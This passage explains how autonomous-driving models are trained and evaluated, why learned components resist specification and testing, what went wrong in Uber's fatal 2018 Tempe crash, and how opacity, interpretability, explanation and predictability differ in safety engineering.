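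The simulator also has to respond to the model. Waymo compares replaying recorded traffic to stepping into a video, since the other cars carry on regardless of what the model does. In a closed-loop simulation, they brake or make room as real drivers might. The model then encounters the results of its own errors, including situations it has drifted into that are missing from recordings of human driving.

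*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained models by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and tested both in a driving simulator on scenes they had not seen. The imitation model's improvement levelled off at around 20,000 training scenes. With no more than 10,000 scenes, the reinforcement-learning model had far fewer collisions than the imitation model and left the road far less often. It also made 99% of the possible progress towards its goals, so it did not avoid crashes by staying still.

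*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) calls the gap between simulated and real roads a foundational problem. Swift, a racing drone that Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel described in *Nature* in 2023, shows one way to narrow such a gap. A network trained on labelled images found the gates of the course, and the drone combined this with data from its motion sensors to estimate its position. A second network, with only two layers of 128 units, turned that estimate into thrust and turning commands. It learned from about 100 million simulated steps, which took less than an hour on one workstation. It was rewarded for progress towards the next gate and penalised for crashing. The researchers then flew the real drone, measured how its motion differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulator and trained the network further.

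Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots and set the fastest time. The course was fixed, though, and Swift had not been trained to continue after a crash, which the human pilots sometimes did. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single camera beat champion pilots at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

By 2026, developers of driving systems commonly trained a model by imitation first, then refined it by reinforcement learning. Waymo trains its driving model with rewards and penalties in simulation. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that closed-loop reinforcement learning improved the simulated driving of the company's newest small model by 48.9% over the best version trained without it.

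### From separate modules to joint training

When perception and planning are separate programs, engineers have to decide what passes between them. Anything they leave out, such as which way a pedestrian is looking, never reaches the planner. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that for driving you can't "just enumerate a set of variables" and expect them to be enough.

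In end-to-end training, the algorithm measures the loss on the final trajectory and calculates its slope for every parameter in the system, including those in the layers that process the camera images. These layers then learn from the data to pass on whatever information improves the driving.

Waymo trains its system in this way but keeps three large modules. The perception network described above handles fast reactions. A vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but this model can signal that the car should take another route. A third network uses the outputs of the other two to forecast traffic and produce trajectories. Waymo keeps the fast network because vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging exact positions.

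Tesla and the British company Wayve instead emphasise a single network. Both launched new services within hours of each other in early September 2026. Wayve began human-supervised rides with Uber in London (Wayve, 2026). *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*, published by The Information, reports that Tesla started carrying paying customers in a few driverless Cybercabs in Austin, at a launch closed to the press and public. The contrast with Waymo may be smaller than the companies suggest. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram of its system includes a separate "safety expert sub-system", about which little is public.

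### How a vision-language-action model produces a trajectory

A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model that also produces text, often presented as the reasons for its actions. Some also accept spoken or written instructions. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) warn that such instructions create a new hazard, since a passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

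*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model, from NVIDIA. The model cuts each camera image into patches and turns them into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The model then uses these tokens and the car's recent motion to generate a short text that gives a driving decision and its causes, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the road.

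A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory. It starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into one plausible plan, a technique called flow matching. Different random starts can lead to different plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The action expert uses this technique because copying the average of what human drivers did can be dangerous. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it.

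The plan consists of 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second, giving the car's acceleration and its curvature, meaning how sharply it turns. The network refines these numbers from random starting values. For example, an acceleration might start at +1 metre per second squared when a human driver in the same situation would have braked at −4. During training, the network is given values part of the way between random starts and human choices, and learns to predict the full change from start to choice, here −4 − 1 = −5. In use, it takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted change. If every prediction is right, the value goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0, and reaches −4 after ten steps.

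Ordinary mechanics converts the planned accelerations and curvatures into positions. If a car travelling at 13.89 metres per second (50 km/h) brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it slows to 13.49 metres per second in the first tenth of a second and travels 1.37 metres. At that rate it stops after about 24 metres, just short of a pedestrian 25 metres away. Planning in accelerations and curvatures gives smoother paths than predicting positions directly, because recorded positions contain sensor noise.

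*Alpamayo-R1* trained the model in stages, first to output trajectories, then to imitate written reasons paired with human driving, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to produce better trajectories and text that agrees with them. The model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Agreement between text and trajectory does not prove that the text caused the trajectory. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert uses the larger model's stored internal values for the camera images as well as for the text, so information from the images can affect the trajectory without going through the text.

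The newer Alpamayo 2 Super, announced in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters. Developers have to shrink it to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit. NVIDIA says the smaller version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a trajectory. A car at 50 km/h travels up to 2.6 metres in that time. To save time, the model writes out its reasoning only when the situation requires it.

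### What engineers could no longer inspect

Separate modules had the advantage that engineers could inspect what passed between them. After the crash in Tempe, investigators could connect each label that Uber's software gave Herzberg to a forecast of where she would go. A pure end-to-end model need not record any labels, so investigators would have only the camera images, the trajectory and a very large set of numbers computed in between.

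| Design | Example | What engineers can read between sensors and trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Uber's 2018 test system | Object labels, positions and forecasts |
| Modules trained together | Waymo | Objects, road layout and forecasts, alongside learned numbers |
| Single network | Tesla, Wayve | Whatever extra outputs the developer trains it to give |
| Vision-language-action model | Alpamayo | Text, when the model produces it |

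Modules were also easier to test and repair. A team could count how many pedestrians the detector missed, improve the detector, and count again without touching the planner. Motzkus and Bernhard write that end-to-end designs lose the interfaces needed for such tests, so engineers fix failures by changing the training data and retraining, guided mainly by "best guesses". Elluswamy agrees that Tesla's old modular system was much easier to debug. Waymo's engineers can still compare the objects its perception network detects with those known to be in a scene.

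Passing every module test does not guarantee safe driving, because two modules can each meet their targets and still fail together. A detector that finds 99% of pedestrians may miss the ones who most affect the planner's decisions. End-to-end training addresses this problem, which is one reason developers accept the loss of visibility.

Developers can also make a single network's processing somewhat more visible by training it to list nearby objects as an extra output. But the trajectory the network produces may not depend on that list. In a chain of separate programs, the planner works from the list, so it cannot account for a pedestrian missing from it. A single network's list can omit a pedestrian whom the car avoids, or include one whom it is about to hit.

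Written reasoning has the same weakness, and it is slow. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 130 methods that put some form of reasoning between the sensors and the driving decision. Language is still the most common form, but many newer methods use predicted images, maps of occupied space or internal numbers instead. One of them, OneVL, replaced written reasoning with six internal tokens. It scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, compared with 88.29 and 6.58 seconds with written reasoning. Both times are far too long for a moving car, so developers have a strong incentive to cut the written steps further.

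## A learned function has no complete specification

Engineers who cannot read a model's intermediate steps can still check its output if they know what the output should be. For older kinds of software, they know this from a specification, which states what a function must do in every situation that may arise.

### From hazard to test

The National Academies describe a sequence in which safety engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and serious each one is, choose safeguards, write requirements, build the software and test it against those requirements. This works well for the UN rule on minimum following distance, where the hazard is hitting the car in front when it brakes. A tester can set a gap that is too short and check that the car slows down.

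Engineers also record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it. The records show which requirements have no test. They also show which code implements no requirement, and someone has to justify or delete that code. Testers can also count the lines of code that their tests have run, because a line that never ran may mean that a test or requirement is missing.

For a pedestrian detector, the hazard is that the car hits someone, and the requirement is to detect pedestrians. The next step should be to spell out what this requires when only a head and shoulders are visible, or when the person is in a wheelchair, but nobody can write those details down. Developers have a dataset instead. As the National Academies put it, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". Developers also can't record which part of the network meets which requirement,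 because no particular parameters correspond to a requirement about wheelchairs. Processing a single photograph runs practically every line of a network's code, so counting the lines run during testing doesn't show how thorough the testing was.

A dataset covers very little of what a camera might see. One high-definition video frame contains about 6.2 million brightness values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible frames is about 15 million digits long. Nearly all of them would look like static, but nobody could collect all the realistic ones either. The National Academies conclude that a specification made of data will always be incomplete, and that safety then depends on the assumption that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. This assumption is reasonable for a pedestrian in a slightly different coat, but much less useful for a life-size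 poster of a pedestrian, which looks almost the same as a person and needs the opposite answer.

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for the absence of the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system should do. Developers turned to learning because they had no full description of a pedestrian, and a tester would need the same description to show that the trained model is right in general. People can still test the model by judging its output on individual pictures. But a test set is only a collection of such judgements, and somebody has to argue that its pictures are representative of what the system will encounter on the road.

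### Rare cases, changed conditions, deception and shortcuts

A model may fail on a rare case because its training data contain few or no examples of it and because such cases barely affect the average loss. Collecting more pictures helps only if developers know which case is missing.

Distribution shift means that conditions in use differ from those in the training data. The world may have changed, or the developer may have trained the model in a simulator or moved it to a new city. A different mix of familiar cases is also a distribution shift. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people on foot and 20% of wheelchair users. On a street where one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, it misses 1.02% of pedestrians overall. Outside a hospital, where one pedestrian in ten does, the same detector misses 2.9%. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university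 hospital and then installed in one that treats mostly veterans.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to deceive the model, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. People who search for a model's weak spots can find inputs that ordinary traffic would almost never produce, so a low error rate in ordinary traffic offers little protection against such inputs. The best models in the National Academies' 2025 report classified little more than 70% of pictures correctly on a standard test of resistance to these attacks. For some networks, mathematicians can prove that changing the pixels by less than a certain amount will not alter the answer. But these proofs cover only a few kinds of change, and the methods do not scale to large networks.

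A shortcut is a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. One system for telling bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear. Shortcuts are particularly hard to catch by testing, because if the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, the bears in them stand in snow too, and the model scores well. Collecting more pictures from that source would only strengthen the shortcut.

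### Driving models that copy the wrong thing

Recordings of human driving contain many potential shortcuts, because many things a camera sees are consequences of what the driver has just done. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light, visible to the camera, that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on these pictures can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the model drives the car, however, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model lacks the cue it learned to use. If the dashboard is covered during training, a model of the same design has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian ahead.

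The car's own recent movements can have the same effect as the light. If a driver changes action once every five seconds, a model that makes ten decisions a second can be right 98% of the time by repeating the last action. It goes wrong when the driver reacts to something on the road.

De Haan and colleagues support this with an earlier experiment by Wang and others, who trained two models with the same design to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Both received overhead images, and one also received the car's recent path. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the human driver's choices in recordings it was not trained on, so lower is better.

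| Model | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted the human driver's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts varied too much between runs to prove much alone, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in controlled tests. When they displayed the previous action as a number on the screen of the video game *Pong*, the model made better predictions on unseen recordings but played worse.

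To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any combination of its inputs switched off. To choose among the combinations, they either let the network act with different ones and kept those that earned the most reward, or asked an expert what to do in situations where the combinations led to different actions. Recordings alone generally cannot show which combination is right, because the light and the braking go together in all of them, so someone has to change one thing and see what happens.

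Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a paper on robot learning, still calls the problem a standing hazard of imitation learning. It describes a driving version called the inertia problem, in which a model given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Some researchers have blamed such failures on the compounding drift described in the previous section instead of on shortcuts. The two causes are hard to separate because a shortcut does most of its damage once the model is driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out that models can achieve competitive driving scores without any view of the road, using only the car's own motion and its navigation instructions.

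In *CADET* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in SparseDrive, a finished planner. They removed one road user at a time from the planner's internal list and measured how far the planned path moved. They also used each road user's position, speed and type to calculate whether it could physically affect the car. On average, removing a road user that could affect the car moved the path 9.5 times as far as removing one that could not. But in some scenes, removing the most influential of the irrelevant road users moved the path as much as removing a genuine hazard. When the researchers suppressed the irrelevant road users, the standard error scores changed by less than 0.1 metres, so a developer watching those scores would have seen almost no difference.

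The physical test in *CADET* gives a relevance near zero to anything standing still outside the car's path, including a child waiting at the kerb. A planner that slows down for the child is driving well, so some of what the method flags as a shortcut may be sensible caution. To tell shortcuts from caution, someone would have to specify when caution is appropriate, which is the kind of rule that developers could not write.

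### Tempe, second by second

The fatal crash in Tempe is a good test of how much harm comes from a learned model and how much from the engineering around it. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car was travelling at 71 km/h when its radar first detected her. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the system's own records:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast | Response |
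|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
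| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency, holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm, plans to slow gradually |

The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 63 km/h.

The labels were wrong throughout, though "bicycle" was partly right. It is less certain that a learned model caused the error. According to IEEE Spectrum, the software could label someone a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, so a hand-written rule would have caused it. The NTSB's report partly supports this, but it also describes how the software handled people away from crosswalks whom it had identified as pedestrians. If the software could identify them there, the error came from the classifier, which was probably a learned model, and not from the rule.

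The wrong labels did so much damage because of how people had designed the rest of the system. Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Even without a label, two positions a second apart would have shown that something was moving across the road. The software also assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. By contrast, the National Academies recommend that a car leave a very large margin around a novel object that seems able to move.

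Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had also made the car wait one second before braking hard. By then the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping in that distance would have required a steady deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. Tempe police calculated that the car could manage about 9 on that road, but the software limited it to 7 and increased braking so gradually that reaching 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds. After the one-second wait, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the design ruled it out, even though it would have made the impact less severe.

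These choices stemmed from the lack of a requirement for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. People at the company knew about the hazard, but it never became a requirement for the software, which was an ordinary failure of the old method of writing requirements by hand.

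So most of the fault lay in the hand-written logic and the missing requirement, and the misclassification was an error the designers should have expected. A simulation by Volvo, which built the car, supports this. In it, the factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had disabled partly because the two systems' radars could interfere, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so this is a best case. In Uber's simulation, software from six months after the crash began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had by then improved both the perception and the logic, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more.

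The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The agency listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

### Standards for a system that works as designed

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, but ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics and software, deals with malfunctions, in which a system departs from its intended behaviour. Engineers following the standard rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it, and the rating determines how strict the development process must be. A broken radar or a programming mistake falls within this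 standard, but software that discards a pedestrian's earlier positions by design fits the definition of a malfunction much less well.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that remain even when nothing has broken. These can come from the limits of a sensor or algorithm, a gap in the specification, or foreseeable misuse. Engineers classify driving situations as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They make the known hazardous situations safer and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. Pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe were a known hazard that Uber left in place. A type of vehicle that nobody has built yet is an unknown hazard, and engineers cannot calculate how many unknown hazards remain.

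ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles, including how to set requirements for training data. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Following these documents is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. None of them defines a pedestrian in a way that a tester could use.

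### The York method

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, helped shape that guidance. It produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In six stages, developers define the component's role and surroundings, write its safety requirements, justify the data, train the model, verify it on data that the training team has not used, and check that it still performs in the finished vehicle. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied the method to a pedestrian emergency-braking system in a simulator.

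*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a stop-sign detector. When a stop sign on the car's route is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95% of frames. It must also report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The developers translate these requirements into a combined accuracy score of at least 0.90, which the detector must reach across six kinds of variation, such as rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

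These figures depend on assumptions about how errors are distributed. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate of false signs means one about every three seconds, so the car has to ignore signs that appear only briefly. If errors in different frames were independent, five false signs in a row would occur about once in ten billion sets of five frames. But an advertisement that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Similarly, a detector could reach a good average by finding most signs in every frame and missing a few altogether.

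For their data requirements, Paterson and colleagues ask for samples of every viable combination of the six kinds of variation in their example. Each kind has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations in all. The developers in the example have too few pictures of heavy rain and fill the gap with synthetic images. Even a complete set would cover only the variations that somebody thought to list. The method's earlier *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives, as an illustration, a requirement that a detector find pedestrians "that are on or close to the crossing" from 50 metres away. A developer who required nothing more would have left out pedestrians elsewhere on the road, as Uber's system had when Herzberg was killed three years earlier.

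Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know how best to define precise safety metrics, justify the data requirements, or monitor whether the evidence remains valid in use. They designed the method mainly for supervised learning in perception and prediction. They leave extending it to reinforcement learning for future work, and their paper is not primarily about large language models, although many of the newest planners use reinforcement learning, large language models, or both.

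### What the National Academies found

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. They compare the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common safety target of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose, since the accuracy figure is per image and such targets are often per hour of operation, but the gap is very large either way. Redundancy could close it only under ideal conditions. If six components were each wrong 3% of the time and their errors were completely independent, all six would be wrong together less than once in a billion cases, but six cameras looking into the same fog do not make independent errors. The report therefore suggests combining cameras with other kinds of sensors, such as radar and lidar, and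 designing the whole system to tolerate errors in its components.

It also proposes replacing a single accuracy figure with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. Each scenario would have its own accuracy target and training data, so that good results on empty motorways could not offset poor ones at crossings. Separate teams would write their own requirements, and disagreement between them would warn that something was missing. This makes omissions less likely, but all the teams could still miss the same case. The National Academies accept that some assumptions behind such a system cannot be checked before people start using it. Developers can add evidence from miles driven and safeguards that run alongside the model, but the dataset remains an incomplete specification.

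Burton and colleagues identify two further gaps that can arise when an autonomous system causes harm. A responsibility gap exists when the normal conditions for holding a person morally responsible are missing, and a liability gap exists when the normal conditions for compensating the victim are missing. The responsibility gap was narrow in Tempe, where one person was supposed to be watching the road and investigators could trace specific design decisions to a company. It would be wider if a driverless car hit someone because of a learned shortcut that nobody had chosen and no test had revealed.

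To find shortcuts before that happens, the National Academies recommend changing a detail that should not matter, such as the background of a picture, and checking whether the output changes. They also want learned components to have an "explanation capability" that lets engineers see which parts of an image led to a prediction. An engineer who saw that a bear detector depended on the snow would know what was wrong with it, even if it had passed every test.

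## Opacity, interpretability, explanation and predictability told apart

Reading a model, explaining its behaviour and predicting it do not always go together. An engineer who discovers that a bear detector relies on snow can explain its mistakes and predict new ones, such as labelling a husky on a ski slope a bear, even though the network is as hard to read as before.

A model is opaque if people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Interpretability is a property of the model, the degree to which people can follow that process. An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a system produced a particular output. It may come from outside the model, for example from an investigator or a second program, and it is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the output. Predictability is the degree to which people can foresee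 what a system will do, whether or not they know why.

Bathaee combines two of these ideas by defining the "black box problem" as an inability both to understand a model's decisions fully and to predict them. But if a drone's rule is to pass obstacles on the left or the right according to a coin toss, anyone can understand the rule without being able to predict which way the drone will go. *Algorithmic fog of war* points out that designers may deliberately build randomness into a weapon so that enemies cannot exploit predictable behavior.

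McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, distinguish local explanations of a single output, such as why a car braked at a given moment, from global explanations of the whole model, such as what makes the car brake in general. They add that the technical methods describe what a model did but do not justify it. A method might correctly show that a planner gave little weight to a cyclist's distance, but the people who chose the training data and approved the result would still have to judge whether that weight was acceptable.

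### Secret models and unreadable ones

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that people call a model a black box either because it is too complicated to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a scoring system that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions, is secret. Its documentation suggests people could understand it if the owner published it.

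UniAD, a research model for driving, is the opposite case because its developers have published its parameters. That allowed Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, to run the model in a simulator and replace its planner. But the parameters still do not explain why UniAD drives as it does.

*Algorithmic fog of war* warns that a whole system may be opaque even if people can interpret every model in it. For example, one rule might slow a car near pedestrians, and another might make it change lanes after ten seconds of slow driving. Together they could make the car pull out to overtake beside a crowded pavement, which neither rule's author intended. Checking for such interactions is easy with two rules but not with several hundred. Conversely, a system with an opaque part can be fairly easy to follow overall. In Tempe, investigators could trace the car's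 behaviour from each label to the next forecast without knowing why the classifier had chosen the label.

Bathaee also divides black boxes into strong and weak ones. With a strong black box, nobody can find out which inputs decided an outcome, even by experimenting on the model afterwards. With a weak one, experiments can roughly rank the inputs by importance, which allows some imprecise prediction. The planner in *CADET* is a weak black box, because removing road users one at a time showed which of them changed the planned path most. Bathaee calls both types idealisations. A model that people can run freely will rarely be a strong black box, since anyone can change an input and see what happens. The strong type is more likely where the owner's secrecy prevents such experiments.

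### Why visible numbers can be unreadable

Bathaee attributes opacity to complexity and dimensionality. Complexity comes from the number of parts and the connections between them. A person reading one parameter a second without a break would need about three days for NVIDIA's 2016 steering network and more than a thousand years for Alpamayo 2 Super. Even then they would learn little, because the effect of each parameter depends on the others. For example, if a unit's total is negative for one image, its output becomes zero and the parameters that multiply that output have no effect, though the same parameters may decide the result for the next image.

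Dimensionality is the number of inputs that a model weighs together. When a support vector machine separates two groups using height and weight, the boundary is a line on a graph. With three measurements it is a surface, and with 17 nobody can picture it. Testing a model with 17 measurements at every combination of ten values for each would take 10¹⁷ runs.

A model with many inputs can still be readable. People can go through a weighted sum of a thousand named quantities term by term, though this is tedious. Camera images are harder because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The same pixel may show tarmac in one frame and a child's coat in the next, so a list of the most important pixels would not amount to a rule. A network builds its own features from the pixels, and McDermid and colleagues warn that these may not match the features people use, which would make the model hard to interpret even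 if someone could inspect it.

### Testing the definitions

The definitions give different verdicts on some familiar things:

| Case | Can people follow the whole? | Can people trace one output? | Can people foresee what it will do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with 10,000 final branches | No | Yes, in about 14 steps | Yes, by following the branches |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance table | No | Only to an entry in the table | Yes, by looking it up |
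| Neural network that compresses the table | No | Only as arithmetic | Largely, by running it in advance |
| Human driver | No | Only through the driver's own account | Roughly |
| Drug whose mechanism is unknown | No | No | On average |

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. If the tree is evenly balanced, fourteen questions can reach any of 10,000 endings, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A passenger who asks why the car braked can therefore get a short and completely faithful answer from a tree that nobody could understand as a whole. Rudin notes that large logical models can have this property. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a large comparison of readable methods, uses the size of a tree as a stand-in for its interpretability, because many aspects of interpretability depend on human judgement. This tree does badly by that measure, even though every one of its outputs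 has a short explanation.

The collision-avoidance table is part of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) set out to shrink the table in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It describes an encounter with another aircraft using seven quantities, including the other aircraft's distance and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. For each of 120 million combinations of these quantities, the table scores five possible instructions: carry on, or turn left or right at one of two rates. The aircraft follows the instruction with the highest score.

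Anyone can look up an entry in the table, but it contains only five scores, without the reasons for them. The reasons lie in how engineers made the table. They wrote a mathematical model of an encounter, and a program calculated which instructions would best avoid collisions without too many disruptive alerts. Nobody trained the table on examples, but it is no easier to read as a whole than many learned models.

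The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, so Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce it in 2.4 megabytes. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes the version that researchers now use for testing, which has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units across six hidden layers. If the units are spread evenly over the layers, each network has about 13,300 parameters, and all 45 together have about 600,000, compared with the table's 600 million scores. The networks are no easier to read than the table, despite having a thousandth as many numbers, because each parameter affects a great many scores.

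The compression also changed the system's behaviour. With a training loss designed to preserve the table's choices, the network gave the same turning instruction as the table 90 to 94% of the time. But it did better than the table on most measures in simulated encounters, partly because it smoothed the jumps between entries. Engineers can run the network on all 120 million combinations before any aircraft flies with it, and researchers have proved some facts about its outputs between those points. Nobody could run a car's network on every image its camera might record.

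A human driver is opaque too. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, observes that we do not understand how people make decisions and often accept their justification instead of a description of the mechanism. A driver may sincerely give a wrong account of a crash, much as the participants in the electric-shock experiment could not say which syllables they were reacting to. Road users still predict each other's behaviour fairly well. A short driving test supports such predictions because examiners already know a lot about people. They can assume that someone who stops for a pedestrian in July will recognise one in the snow, which they cannot assume about a network.

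Doctors could predict aspirin's effect on most patients long before anyone could explain it. Bayer began selling the drug in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Even this explanation did not make aspirin fully predictable. Knowing how it relieves pain had not revealed the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness that studies in the early 1980s linked to aspirin use in children with viral infections.

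A wrong explanation can produce correct predictions for a while. On a private track, a Motional robotaxi stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate emergency-braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close. The driver could predict that the car would stop, but not when it might fail to stop, such as at a higher speed.

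After the crash in Tempe, investigators explained the car's behaviour second by second, but the operator had no way to foresee that the software would keep discarding Herzberg's earlier positions.

### Rudin's case for readable models

*Algorithmic fog of war* says opaque models "sacrifice transparency for performance". Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. *Improving Explanations* (2026) says the question is still contentious, partly because researchers have no objective measure of interpretability.

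Rudin wants developers to use models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions. She objects to the common practice of building an opaque model and then a second one to explain it. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person receiving the explanation cannot tell which cases those are.

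Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these three rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A longer questionnaire is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

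The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and by Rudin's account people could read it if it were public, so the three rules beat a secret model rather than an unreadable one. Two of her other examples are more relevant. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team could read the results, so it found errors in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation attached, but readable models performed just as well.

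Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. A finite set of data usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. The search for it can be slow. Rudin's rule-finding algorithm minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the amount of accuracy that the developer would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible list is a hard computing problem, although the algorithm solved the Broward County case in under a minute.

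### From tables to camera images

These examples use tables in which every column already has a meaning, such as age or number of arrests, because people turned their observations into those columns beforehand. A pedestrian detector has to derive meaningful features from sensor data itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

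Her answer for images is a network with an extra layer that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from the training images. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat look like those of known sparrows. The network reaches its answer by adding up these similarities, and its accuracy was close to that of the ordinary network it was built from. But the earlier layers still calculate the similarities, so people can see that the network matched one throat with another without knowing whether it matched the colour, the shape or the background.

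*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of such models in medical imaging, reports that several match opaque models, though they are more complex in design and harder to train. Explicit explanations are most common in classification, where a model labels a whole picture. Of 22 classification studies, 17 provided explanations based on parts or past cases, compared with 9 of 52 studies of other tasks. None of the 27 studies of segmentation, or outlining objects within a picture, did so. This gap matters for driving because a car has to locate people as well as label them.

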